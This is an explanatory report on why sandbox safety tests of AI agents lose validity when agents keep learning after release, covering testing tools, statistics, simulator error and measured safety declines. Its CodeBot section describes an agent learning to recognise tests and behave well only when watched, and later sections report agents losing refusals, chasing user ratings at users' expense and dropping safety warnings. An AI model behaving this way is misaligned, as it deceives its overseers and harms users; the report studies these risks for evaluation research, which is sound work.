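# Sandbox safety testing of AI agents that keep learning after release

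## What a sandbox test is and what it means for an agent to keep learning

An AI agent is a program, usually with a large language model at its core, that carries out tasks over many steps by reading files, running commands, sending messages and responding to the results. Before releasing an agent, a developer needs to find out how it behaves without testing it on real customers. Developers and government institutes therefore put the agent in a sandbox, a simulated or sealed environment where its actions have no effect on the outside world, and watch what it does. If it behaves well enough, the developer releases it.

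Used this way, the test determines which agents may be released. The dangerous error is a false pass, in which an agent passes the test and later behaves unsafely in use. Some false passes are unavoidable because no test covers every situation an agent will meet. But agents have begun to learn from the work they do after release, which can also cause false passes. An agent can behave well in the test without pretending, and then change as it learns.

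### From simulated task to release decision

Petri, an open-source testing tool, illustrates the procedure. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched it in October 2025. A researcher starts with seed instructions, a short description of a situation to try. For example, a seed might describe a user who wants every software test in a project to pass by five o'clock, when the quickest way to achieve that is to delete the failing test. A second language model, the auditor, acts out the situation with the agent over many turns. It plays the user and makes up the output of any tool the agent calls, so a command to delete a file returns a plausible confirmation but deletes nothing. The version in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* comes with more than 170 ready-made seeds.

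A third model, the judge, then scores each transcript against the same rubric, which covers questions such as whether the agent deceived the user or went along with a harmful request. One transcript is weak evidence because a language model's output varies from run to run. Bloom, a companion tool from Anthropic, therefore generates many scenarios around a single behaviour to measure how often the agent shows it.

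The threshold is the rate, or level of ability, that counts as too high, and the developer usually sets it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes one example. Under the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it can discover vulnerabilities that nobody knew about in a wide range of well-defended software and turn them into working attacks, with no need for step-by-step human direction. OpenAI concluded that its Astra model met this description and therefore required stronger safeguards, so the decision at the end of a test is not always a plain yes or no.

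Release can also happen in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safeguards for each stage. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes. Once its own staff use them, it tests their alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) and watches them closely. When the public gets access, it adds protections against misuse and misalignment.

These tests inform safety assessments of AI models. Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says the UK's AI Security Institute also made it a major part of its testing for whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

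### The premise that the agent stays the same

A good score in a sandbox test supports a release decision only if the agent tested is the same one people use after release. Testers rarely state this premise because the usual way of building language models has made it true or nearly true.

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), Oxford researcher Fazl Barez describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine what it does with an input. The developer then freezes the weights, which means it stops changing them. The model that a government institute tests and reports on is therefore the same one the public gets. To improve the model, the developer collects feedback, trains a new version away from users, and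 tests that version. Conversations with users do not change the released model's weights.

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) separates two assumptions in this premise. One is that the system will respond the same way next month as it does today, and the other is that it responds the same way to every user. The paper also states the premise mathematically. At any moment a system has an internal state *z*, which may include its weights, its stored notes and the conversation so far. Given an input *x*, it draws its output from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*). In a frozen system *z* keeps the value it had at release, so the distribution depends only on *x*, and a tester who tries enough inputs gets results that will still hold next year. In a system that learns, *z* changes, so the tester has measured *p* at one value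 of *z* but users get outputs drawn at other values.

Developers try to make the tested agent resemble the released one. An add-on that Anthropic calls Dish lets the third version of Petri run tests with the model's real system prompt (its standing instructions) and the real software that surrounds it in use. This reduces the differences between the two agents on the day of release, but it can do little about differences that emerge months later as the released agent keeps learning.

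Barez illustrates that later gap with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. When evaluators test whether it will write malware, it refuses and explains why. They also find that it has limited ability to help exploit known vulnerabilities, gives appropriate warnings, and writes secure code by default. CodeBot passes, and under the usual sequence the result stays valid until CodeBot version 2.

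If CodeBot learns on the job, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. This is commercially useful because a frozen CodeBot trained in January has no information about a software library released in March, and it will repeat a mistake even after users have corrected it many times. But by month six, users have a different assistant from the one the evaluators tested, and Barez describes three ways the test result could be out of date.

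CodeBot may have become more capable by learning exploitation techniques from security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons. If so, the finding of "limited ability" is now false, though nobody intended this.

CodeBot may also refuse less. Users push back on refusals by saying, often truthfully, that they are security professionals who need the code to test a client's defences. If the procedure that updates CodeBot favours responses that satisfy users, CodeBot learns from thousands of these exchanges that people who push back usually have a good reason, and its threshold for refusing gradually drops.

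Or CodeBot may have learned to recognise tests. Evaluators use formal questions, systematic probing and certain turns of phrase more often than ordinary users do, and a model can become more cautious when it encounters them. This change is harder to detect than the growth in skill or the loss of refusals. An evaluator who reran the original tests in month six would have a fair chance of noticing that CodeBot now writes exploits, but a CodeBot that behaves well only when the questions look like a test would get the same reassuring scores as before. Barez argues that testing more often might even make this worse, since a model that learns from all its interactions also learns from its tests.

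CodeBot is a thought experiment with no measurements. It shows that a test result can stop being valid through ordinary use, without any attacker or bad intent. Only experiments can determine how often and how fast this happens to real agents.

### Three levels of learning

The CodeBot story is about changes to weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Barez, also consider other ways of learning. They sort learning systems into three levels by where the systems store what they have learned.

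At the first level, learning happens within a session. The conversation so far accumulates in the model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, and affects each new response. For example, if a user tells Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that a project uses four-space indentation, it will normally stick to that for the rest of the session. According to Anthropic's documentation, the next session starts with a fresh context window. An instruction given only in conversation can drop out even earlier, when the software condenses a long session to save room. Unless someone writes a lesson down, it doesn't carry over, so a user can get rid of an unwanted one by starting a new session.

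The second level is stored memory, which consists of notes, skills or records that an agent writes and then reads in later sessions, while its weights stay the same. ChatGPT is the best-known example. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a new version of a background process that goes through a user's past chats and builds a memory from them without the user having to ask. Preferences, projects and constraints carry over into new conversations.

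According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a user who wants to remove a saved memory at its source has to delete the memory itself, the chat where the information first came up, and any copies in files or connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" leaves the source in place. The summary that users can inspect does not list everything the memory may draw on. Claude Code's own notes are plain text files that remain on the user's machine until the user or Claude edits or deletes them. Both products are at the second level, but Claude Code's text files are more useful for working out what an agent has learned.

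At the third level, experience changes the system's own parameters, which for a language model mostly means its weights. Composer, a coding model from the company Cursor, comes close to this. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes how Cursor turns users' responses to the model's work into rewards and uses them to adjust all the weights. After some tests, Cursor puts the new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) into service, as often as every five hours. What the model learns from one user reaches everyone who gets the next checkpoint, and that user has no file to delete to undo it. A developer that has kept an earlier checkpoint can go back to it, but loses everything the model has learned since. Removing one bad lesson and keeping the rest would mean editing the weights directly, and Barez notes that nobody knows how to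 do that reliably.

Composer is an imperfect example of an agent that keeps learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new releases from AI providers and one-off fine-tuning (extra training that a user orders), because neither adapts to experience continuously and on its own. Strictly, each Composer checkpoint is a new release. But the training cycle draws on live use and can repeat several times a day, unlike a yearly model launch. Composer also learns centrally, with one model for everybody. Memory and weight changes can instead stay with a single user, as ChatGPT's memories do. Each instance, or running copy, then has its own experience and gradually becomes an agent that no evaluator has seen.

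In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) use a notation that distinguishes the two lasting kinds of learning. They write an agent's state as a pair (*θ*, *M*), where *θ* is the weights and *M* is whatever else persists between tasks, such as memories and skills. After each task, an update rule *U* takes the old pair and the history of tasks, actions and feedback, and returns a new pair. Second-level learning changes only *M*, learning through weights changes *θ*, and some systems change both. Learning that ends with the session changes neither.

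Researchers disagree about whether a change in *M* alone counts as continual learning, the usual term in the literature. Barez thinks it doesn't, because when ChatGPT recalls your name it is looking something up while the underlying model stays the same, and you can delete a retrieved document that turns out to be harmful. Pacchiardi and colleagues do count memory. Barez's distinction seems sensible for someone who has to repair an agent, although ChatGPT's scattered memories blur it. It matters less for someone who has to rely on a test. If an agent writes itself a note that a certain safety check only wastes time, and skips the check from then on, the old test result is as wrong about that agent as it would be if a change in weights had caused the same habit.

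This report therefore follows the wider usage. A learning agent is one whose experience in use changes how it later behaves, whether through stored memory or through weights, and a fixed agent is one whose way of responding does not change with experience after the test. What a tester can inspect and undo still depends on the mechanism, so each finding needs a label for the kind of learning it concerns. Learning within a session is a milder case because it disappears when the session ends, and a sandbox test that runs for a whole session already includes some of it. It becomes a problem mainly when sessions in use run much longer than those in the test.

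In late 2026, the first level is everywhere, in both chat apps and agents, and the second is now common too. OpenAI describes applying memory to hundreds of millions of users, and in June it was preparing to extend the new system to free users. Anthropic's Claude Code writes notes for itself by default in sessions on a user's own machine.

Learning through weights remains rare in products, though it can still reach many people. Cursor's autocomplete model is a second example. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that it handles over 400 million requests a day and improves from the suggestions that users accept or reject. Elsewhere, learning through weights is mostly a research topic. In November 2026 Tan and colleagues described adapting memories or skills around fixed weights as a common approach, and wrote that how to train weights effectively on the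 sparse feedback from real use was "under-explored". In January Barez had judged that the most advanced models did not yet have continual learning at scale, in the narrow sense of changing weights. OpenAI can also use ChatGPT conversations to improve its models if a user leaves the relevant setting on, but it treats this separately from memory, and the process fits the old pattern of training one version after another.

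Pacchiardi and colleagues define a frozen system strictly, as one that does not adapt even within a conversation. Hardly any widely used assistant today is frozen by that definition. Although the weights usually stay fixed, the agent that the user deals with often adapts.

People also keep changing through experience for decades after they take a test. Societies still use tests to license drivers and doctors, so testing something that keeps learning can evidently be worthwhile.

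For AI agents, that leaves the questions of whether a sandbox test designed for fixed agents still filters out the unsafe ones when the agents keep learning, and how the test must change where it does not.

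## Why a pass for a fixed agent says less about a learning one

The distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*) that Pacchiardi and colleagues use describes an agent at a single moment. Following the agent through time also takes its update rule *U*, which computes the next state from the input *x*, the agent's output *y* and any feedback *r*, such as a user's correction or an error message:

*z*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*z*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *y*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

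A whole session counts as one input here. For a fixed agent, *U* always returns the starting state *z*₀. For an agent with stored memory, *U* is the software that writes, merges and deletes notes. For an agent that learns through its weights, *U* is a training procedure.

### A fixed function of histories

A learning agent's state may change from day to day, but *z*₀ and *U* stay as the developer released them. Anyone who had both, and a full record of one instance's history, could work out its present state and so the probability of everything it might do next. If *U* involves chance, as training usually does, the calculation gives probabilities over states instead of a single state. Either way, *z*₀ and *U* together define a function from learning histories to behaviour, and this function does not change when the agent learns.

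*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent in just this way. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, people usually separate the policy, a fixed way of choosing actions, from the agent that searches for a good policy. Abel and colleagues drop this distinction. They define a history as a sequence of actions and observations, and an agent as any function that assigns to each history a probability distribution over the next action.

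A learning agent can be tested even though its behavior changes, because the function from its history and current task to its response stays fixed. The difficulty is that the tester has to sample histories as well as tasks. A fixed agent responds to a task in the same way whatever came before, so a random sample of tasks is a sample of everything it does. Testing a fresh copy of a learning agent only shows how it behaves with the shortest histories. To find out how it behaves in month six, a tester has to sample histories that are six months long.

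The tester cannot simply write these histories in advance. What the agent does affects what its user asks next, so the sandbox has to respond to the agent's actions. A history must also include everything the update rule uses. For ChatGPT's memory, that is mostly one person's chats and files. Cursor's Composer learns centrally, so its history must include the interactions of all the users whose feedback goes into training. A developer who rewrites the memory software has released a different function, and the old sample of histories may not apply to it.

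### Agents that never stop learning

Testing would be easier if learning agents eventually stopped learning, because a developer could wait until then and test the result as a fixed agent. Abel and colleagues define precisely what it means for an agent never to stop learning.

"A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning" starts from a "basis", a set of simpler agents that the designer treats as the available ways of behaving. For a neural network, the basis might be all possible settings of its weights. A learning rule selects one member of the basis after each history, so any learning agent amounts to a series of switches between members. An agent is a continual learning agent relative to that basis if there is no possible history after which it matches a single member for ever. A continual reinforcement learning problem is one where all the best agents are of this kind.

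*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) gives the example of a network with 64 parameters, trained by repeated small adjustments. If the adjustments shrink to zero, the network settles on its final parameters. If the agent instead keeps tuning the size of its adjustments and that size never reaches zero, its parameters never settle.

Abel and colleagues compared two learning agents in a simulated grid where the layout and rewards switched at random between ten versions, on average once every thousand steps. Over 250 runs, the agent that kept adjusting earned more reward than the one whose adjustments shrank to zero. As they note, this is unsurprising. An agent that settles would be easy to test once it had done so, but it does its job less well in a changing world, so developers have a commercial reason to release one that keeps learning.

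Whether an agent counts as settled depends on which agents are in the basis. Suppose an agent has frozen weights and a growing store of notes. If the basis contains complete agents, each with its own weights and note-taking software, this agent is a member and has settled by the day of release. If the basis contains only agents with a fixed set of notes, it may never settle. The disagreement over whether memory is "really" continual learning seems to be partly about which basis to use. A tester should choose a basis whose members behave in a constant way, because only those agents are safe to treat as fixed.

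Abel and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent ever settles. This has modest practical importance because it concerns arbitrary agents, and they expect some special cases to be easier. One easy case is an agent whose designer switches off learning on a set date, since the agent settles on that date.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) builds on the same definition and adds practical requirements that are further from sandbox conditions. The agent works within stated limits on storage and computation, nobody tells it where one task ends and the next begins, and no reset erases the consequences of what it has done. Ordinary sandbox tests depend on resets, since every task starts from a clean copy of the agent in a clean environment.

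Behdin and colleagues think many agents should keep learning after release. They consider the objection that fixed policies are safer because developers can test them exhaustively, and reply that the world changes anyway, so a fixed policy either degrades or needs people to retrain it, and both carry risks. This is a fair argument for letting agents learn, but it doesn't restore the value of the original test. If a fixed agent fails in month six, the tester can at least assume that the world changed, but with a learning agent, the world, the agent or both may have changed.

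### How many clean trials a safety claim needs

Sampling an agent's possible histories takes many trials. If an agent fails each independent trial with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 such trials, the upper limit is about 1%.

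Suppose a developer wants to show that an agent has at most a 1% chance of any serious failure over 10,000 tasks. If the agent is fixed, each task is a separate trial, and the failure rate per task can be at most about one in a million. Setting 3/*n* to that rate gives *n* = 3 million clean tasks. The tester can run them in any order and on as many machines as the budget allows.

If the agent learns, one trial is a whole learning history. The tester needs 300 clean histories of 10,000 tasks each, which is again 3 million tasks. The total is the same because the tester can divide a fixed agent's 3 million tasks into 300 blocks afterward and treat each block as a history. The tester can't do this with a learning agent, which must do all the tasks in a history in order and in the same instance, so that it starts task 9,000 with everything it learned from the first 8,999.

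The main difficulty is therefore time. If a task takes ten minutes, a developer with enough computers could in principle test the fixed agent in ten minutes. The learning agent needs at least 69 days, however many computers there are, because it must do 10,000 of these tasks one after another. Simulated tasks may run faster than real ones, which would shorten the test, but the agent would still have to do them in sequence. If the developer changes the underlying model or the memory software on day 40, the test may have to start again. For an agent that learns centrally, each of the 300 trials must simulate everyone whose use feeds the training.

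Both calculations assume that the sandbox presents the same kinds of tasks as real use, and that each kind comes up as often. They also assume that the tester would notice a failure.

One very long history cannot always replace 300 separate ones. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes an algorithm with two options, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. If its first user is of one type, it picks the good option for ever, and if the first user is of the other type, it picks the bad one for ever. The two types are equally common, so the average reward across runs is 0.5, but any single run gives either 1 or 0 throughout, however long it lasts. Similarly, an agent whose lasting behaviour depends on its first user could be safe in half its instances and unsafe in the other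 half, and a tester who watched one instance for ten years would see only one of the two.

Real algorithms can give more consistent results than this. Li and colleagues ran three standard learning algorithms 100 times each on random halves of a large set of website records, and the spread in the estimated click rate was at most about 2.4% of its average. They concluded that a single run of such an algorithm on a large dataset is already quite reliable. This is encouraging for estimating averages but not for detecting rare serious failures, because a few bad histories among hundreds would barely change an average click rate.

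### An agent that changes after task 5,000

A hypothetical agent writes a note after each task and can store 5,000 of them. When the store is full, the software starts condensing old notes, and one of the first it drops is the developer's warning never to run a certain command on a live database. From then on, the agent runs the command whenever it would save time.

A tester who starts a fresh copy of the agent for each task will never see this happen. After 3 million tasks without a failure, the tester can correctly conclude that a fresh copy fails less than once in a million tasks. But every copy that stays in use long enough loses the warning, so the pass is false even though the agent did not pretend during the test and the tester made no statistical mistake about fresh copies.

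Longer tests help only if they run long enough for the problem to appear. All of three hundred histories of 4,000 tasks each would also miss it, while a single history of 10,000 tasks would probably reveal it.

The change can also be gradual. Suppose an agent's failure rate starts at zero and rises by one in a billion with each task it completes. At task 10,000, the rate is still only about one in 100,000, but the chance of at least one failure over those 10,000 tasks is about 5%, five times the developer's limit. Fresh-start tests would again find nothing. Testing 300 histories of 1,000 tasks each would have about an 86% chance of finding no failures, while testing 300 full histories of 10,000 tasks would be expected to find around 15.

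To rely on shorter tests, a developer needs another reason to think that the agent's late behaviour will resemble its early behaviour. The update rule might provide one, for instance by limiting how far each update can move the agent, though small changes can still accumulate. Passing fresh-start tests cannot provide one, because those tests include no late behaviour.

### How simulator error grows

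Long histories also pose a problem that unlimited testing time would not solve. A sandbox is a simulation, and its mistakes can build up as a history gets longer.

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) examines how accurate an agent's model of its environment must be before the agent can plan with it. By the paper's "simulation lemma", a policy's average payoff over *T* steps in the model will be within ε of its true value if every probability and payoff in the model is accurate to within roughly (ε / (*N* × *T* × *G*))², where *N* is the number of possible situations and *G* is the largest possible payoff. If a simulation runs for twice as many steps, its errors must be a quarter of the size for the same guarantee to hold.

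Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the exact worst case. Let *e* be the simulator's error per step. Roughly, in any situation and after any action, the simulated response and the real one have at least a share 1 − *e* of their probability in common. (In formal terms, *e* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions.) After one step, then, at least 1 − *e* of the probability lies on outcomes that the sandbox and the world share. Each further step keeps at least a share 1 − *e* of that overlap, so after *T* steps at least (1 − *e*)ᵀ remains. The two distributions can therefore differ by at most

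1 − (1 − *e*)ᵀ

Lobel and Parr prove this for the situation a fixed policy has reached at step *T*. The result also holds for learning agents if "situation" means the whole history so far, because a learning agent is a fixed function of its history.

With *e* = 0.001, which would be a very faithful simulation of a human user, the difference can reach about 5% over 50 steps, 39% over 500, 63% over 1,000 and 99.995% over 10,000. Keeping the difference to 5% over 10,000 steps would require an error of about five in a million per step, some 200 times smaller.

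A fixed agent starts each new task from the same state. If a task takes 50 steps, the sandbox may misrepresent up to 5% of what happens in it, and that limit is the same for the first task and the ten-thousandth. A learning agent starts each task in a state shaped by its earlier ones. After 200 tasks of 50 steps, it has taken 10,000 steps, and a released copy may by then have had an almost entirely different history from any in the sandbox, so it would start task 201 in a state that no tester has seen.

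The same arithmetic limits what a clean record can prove. The chance of a failure in the world is at most the chance in the sandbox plus the difference between the sandbox and the world. For a history of 50 steps, 300 clean runs give an upper limit of about 6%, with 1% from the runs and 5% from the difference. For a history of 10,000 steps, the limit is 100%, which rules nothing out. Even for a fixed agent, an uncertainty of 5% per task is far too large to show a failure rate of one in a million.

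This is a worst case, however, and the example that attains it is unusual. Lobel and Parr imagine two situations, a good one and a bad one. In the real environment, an agent that starts in the good situation stays there. In the simulation, it has a small chance at each step of slipping into the bad situation, from which it never returns. Every error matters, all of them push in the same direction, and nothing corrects them. For a safety test, the dangerous case is the reverse, where the agent can slip in the real environment but not in the sandbox. Most simulator errors are probably less harmful. If a simulated user writes "thanks" where the real one would have written "great", the difference counts as an error in the formula but may not affect what the agent learns.

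Whether errors fade or persist depends on the update rule and on the people and systems around the agent. An agent that regularly discards old notes may lose the effect of a bad simulation, while one that builds new lessons on old ones may retain it. In a chaotic system, even tiny differences would grow. The formula doesn't determine which of these applies to a given agent, but it does show that high per-step accuracy is not enough to establish that a sandbox is accurate over a long learning history.

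### Testing a learner on recorded data

A developer can use records of real users instead of simulating them. Researchers studied this approach well before language-model agents existed, mostly for systems that choose news articles, advertisements or exercises. Those systems learned by updating estimates or small models, so the findings concern learning algorithms in general, not the memory or weights of today's agents.

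Learning algorithms and fixed policies need different evaluation methods. *Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2016) explains why the usual machine learning approach, training on 70% of the data and testing on the other 30%, cannot measure how an algorithm learns. In real use, the algorithm would have made its own choices and so collected different data. To measure its learning, the evaluator has to give it the experience those choices would have produced.

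Li and colleagues found a simple way to do this for the Yahoo front page, where the system had to pick which article to show each visitor. For some visitors, Yahoo had chosen the article at random and recorded whether the visitor clicked. The evaluator goes through these records one by one and has the learning algorithm pick an article for each visitor. If the pick matches the article Yahoo showed, the algorithm receives the click result and learns from it. If not, the evaluator skips the record and the algorithm doesn't change. Li and colleagues prove that every possible history then has the same probability as it would have had in live use.

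With *K* articles, the evaluator can use only one record in *K*, so a history of *T* steps needs about *K* × *T* records. One Yahoo dataset had 40 million recorded events, with around 20 articles available at a time, which is enough for roughly two million steps.

Li and colleagues also checked the method on algorithms that were learning on the live site. Because editorial rules distorted the live click rates, the researchers calculated each algorithm's daily ratio of replayed to live click rate and compared these ratios across algorithms. If the replay were perfect and the rules affected all algorithms equally, the ratios would be the same, and a line fitted to one algorithm's ratios against another's would have a slope of 1. The slope was 1.02 for one pair over 16 days and 1.11 over 18 days for a pair that included a more complex algorithm. This is direct evidence that an evaluator can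 predict how a learning algorithm will perform without releasing it.

Testing a learning algorithm against records of past visitors works because each visitor is more or less independent of the one before, even though the algorithm retains what it has learned. When an agent's actions change what happens next, a record is useful only if it matches the agent's choices several times in a row. With *K* equally likely choices at each of *T* steps, about one record in *K*ᵀ matches at every step.

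Mandel and colleagues ran into this problem with Treefrog Treasure, an educational game about fractions in which the system adjusts the exercises for each child. They had records of 11,550 players. The system has 11 possible actions, so there are 1,331 sequences of three actions and 14,641 sequences of four, already more than there were players.

Three evaluators test a learning algorithm on records of real games. One sorts the records into queues by situation and action and draws from them. Another sorts by situation only and accepts or rejects each record according to how likely the algorithm was to take the recorded action. The third accepts or rejects whole episodes, here one player's game, and returns the algorithm to its earlier state after a rejection. The first two stop when they reach a situation with no records left, and the third stops when it has used all its episodes. In a setting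 with four steps per game, 11,550 real games let the third evaluator follow a learning algorithm through about 260 simulated games on average, and the second through about 174.

Mandel and colleagues show why an evaluator that runs out of records partway through an episode gives wrong results if it discards that episode and starts another. Suppose half of all episodes lead to a situation where the new algorithm prefers an action that the recorded system avoided 99% of the time. The evaluator keeps running out of records there and starting over, so the algorithm learns almost entirely from the other half. This is a serious limitation for safety testing, because records from a cautious agent contain very little about what happens after an incautious action, which is what the tester most needs to know about an agent that may have become less cautious.

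A developer can also use the records to build a model of the environment, which can keep generating data after the records run out. In a small test problem, Mandel and colleagues found that such a model was fairly accurate at first but soon gave very poor estimates, making the algorithm seem to learn much faster than it really would. Their evaluator, which used the records directly, stopped instead of producing such estimates.

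In *Towards Data-Driven Offline Simulations for Online Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Frujeri and colleagues (2022) describe a trade-off between how long a simulated learning history can run and how closely it follows the real one. The trade-off is worse when observations are rich, such as photographs or pages of text, because hardly any occur twice and an evaluator that looks for exact repeats stops almost at once. Tang and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to group observations that reflect the same underlying situation.

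In a simulated grid of 25 cells, where the learner saw only its exact coordinates, the evaluator lasted about 16 rounds of training with the grouping method. Its error in measuring the learner's performance was 0.20, close to the 0.17 it had when it knew the true cells. Cruder evaluators lasted all 50 rounds, but with errors between 1.1 and 1.5. The grouping method assumes that the world has a limited number of underlying situations that keep coming back. That is true of a 25-cell grid, but much harder to defend for an assistant that has worked in one person's email for six months.

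## Measured changes in safety as agents learn

The simplest way to find out whether learning makes an agent less safe is to give it the same safety test before and after it gains experience. Most researchers who have done this report one of two numbers. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the agent turns down. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, or of instructions planted by an outsider, that the agent carries out. The two rates may not add up to 100%, because an agent can accept a harmful request but fail to carry it out.

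A difference between the two tests may have causes other than learning. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at the energy company Enron, dating from the period before its collapse. The assistant's violations accumulated over time, but so did those of a copy without memory, because the messages themselves were becoming more sensitive. The more careful experiments therefore compare the learning agent with a copy that does not learn, using identical tests.

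### Four routes to a less safe agent

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. They looked at four parts of an agent that experience can change: its weights, memory, tools and workflow (the series of steps the software puts each task through).

One of the largest drops in refusals occurred when an agent used memories of its own work. SE-Agent, a coding agent running on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through a standard set of software repair tasks for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4% with the strategies in its context. Its attack success rate rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because it failed at more than half of the requests it accepted. When Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its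 memories as references and decide for itself, refusals rose to 66.9%.

For the workflow route, a program called AFlow spent 20 iterations searching for the arrangement of steps that solved the most coding problems. It started with a single step that generates an answer and ended with three independent attempts and a final step that combines them. The refusal rate for harmful code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and attack success rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The final step tends to favour the more detailed answer, which can be the more harmful one when the request is for malware, even though nothing about the workflow looks dangerous.

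The experiments that updated model weights used self-training, in which a model writes its own exercises and learns from its attempts to solve them. All the models that trained on data they had generated scored worse on safety afterwards. Shao and colleagues tested two of them every ten steps over 200 training steps and found that safety declined gradually. A separate agent that learned to operate a computer stopped refusing harmful requests and began clicking on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

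In each of 25 tool tests, an agent first had to do a harmless task, for which it might write a reusable tool, and then a similar task where security mattered. Across eight models, the second task went wrong 65.5% of the time on average. This high rate shows how often these agents write or use tools insecurely, but it doesn't show whether experience made them worse, because there is no earlier measurement to compare it with.

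### One refund

Shao and colleagues also tested whether agents would learn to chase good ratings at the expense of the people they serve. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a made-up memory of past actions and the feedback they received. In one, a medical agent whose memory showed good feedback for reassurance told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action with the best past feedback over the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the memories, no model did so in any case.

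Because the researchers wrote those memories by hand, the result shows how a bad record can affect an agent, but not how often agents acquire one. In a second experiment, the record built up over 100 rounds of simulated customer service, with ten test queries every ten rounds. The agent's safety stayed stable and then collapsed at round 60. The logs show that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund sometime after round 50 and received a high rating for it. From this it learned the rule that refunds lead to high ratings.

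A tester who checked this agent at round 50 would have seen five stable results in a row. A single event after that round caused the change, so there was no earlier decline from which to predict it. The experiment shows that memory can cause a sudden change, but with only ten queries per test and one reported scenario, it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

### Misleading memories and biased feedback

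*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also tests the effect of feedback, with more models and more cases. It gave nine models a store of memories that mixed correct entries with subtly misleading ones. In 108 cases the agent had to answer a question, for example about health or money, and in 83 it had to use tools. Each case ran for three rounds of related queries, and the agent's own responses were added to the store after each round. In half of the runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers.

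The failure rates are very high, partly because Xie and colleagues count an answer as a failure if it plays down a risk or sounds too confident, even if it recommends nothing dangerous. They found a clear worsening from round to round only with the biased feedback. The results for one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, show why the comparison between rounds needs care.

| Failure rate of Qwen3-Next-80B (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
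|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, no memory | 42.6 | 61.1 | 64.8 |
| Questions, mixed memories | 84.2 | 80.5 | 79.6 |
| Questions, mixed memories and biased feedback | 84.2 | 88.9 | 84.4 |
| Tool tasks, no memory | 77.1 | 84.3 | 88.0 |
| Tool tasks, mixed memories | 78.3 | 80.7 | 84.3 |
| Tool tasks, mixed memories and biased feedback | 77.1 | 81.9 | 89.2 |

Misleading memories nearly doubled the first-round failure rate on the questions but made almost no difference on the tool tasks. The model also got worse from round to round when it had no memory at all. The later queries must therefore be harder, so some of the rise in failures in the other rows is not due to learning.

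Comparing conditions within the same round avoids this problem. In round 3, averaged over the nine models, biased feedback raised failures from 75.2% to 85.5% on the questions and from 84.3% to 90.1% on the tool tasks. This is good evidence that feedback that rewards shortcuts does harm. But these increases are much smaller than the one already caused on the questions by the misleading memories, which the benchmark's designers had inserted.

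### Harmless tasks and growing memories

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents on seven different models learn only from harmless tasks, either on websites or in a simulated household. The agents learned by storing written lessons, while the models' weights stayed fixed. On three safety tests, the attack success rate rose for every model, by 6 to 14 percentage points on the first, about 2 to 7 on the second and 3 to 12 on the third. On a test of harmful browser tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

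A longer prompt alone can change a model's behavior, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then scored 38%, compared with 51% with memories from learning on the job. Other models also stayed near their starting rates. These results suggest that the content of the memories matters more than their length. The SE-Agent experiment lacked this control.

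The researchers then read the cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of these memories listed steps for completing a task, such as opening a cupboard and placing an object inside, but contained nothing about when to stop. In a minority of cases, the memory had only corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it complete a task it had failed before. This explained 39% of the changes for Claude in the simulated household. An agent can therefore look safe in its first test because it is incompetent, and become unsafe as it improves with practice.

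In agents that kept learning, attack success rose mostly early on, then levelled off above its starting point. Zhao and colleagues saw further decline in runs of about 800 steps.

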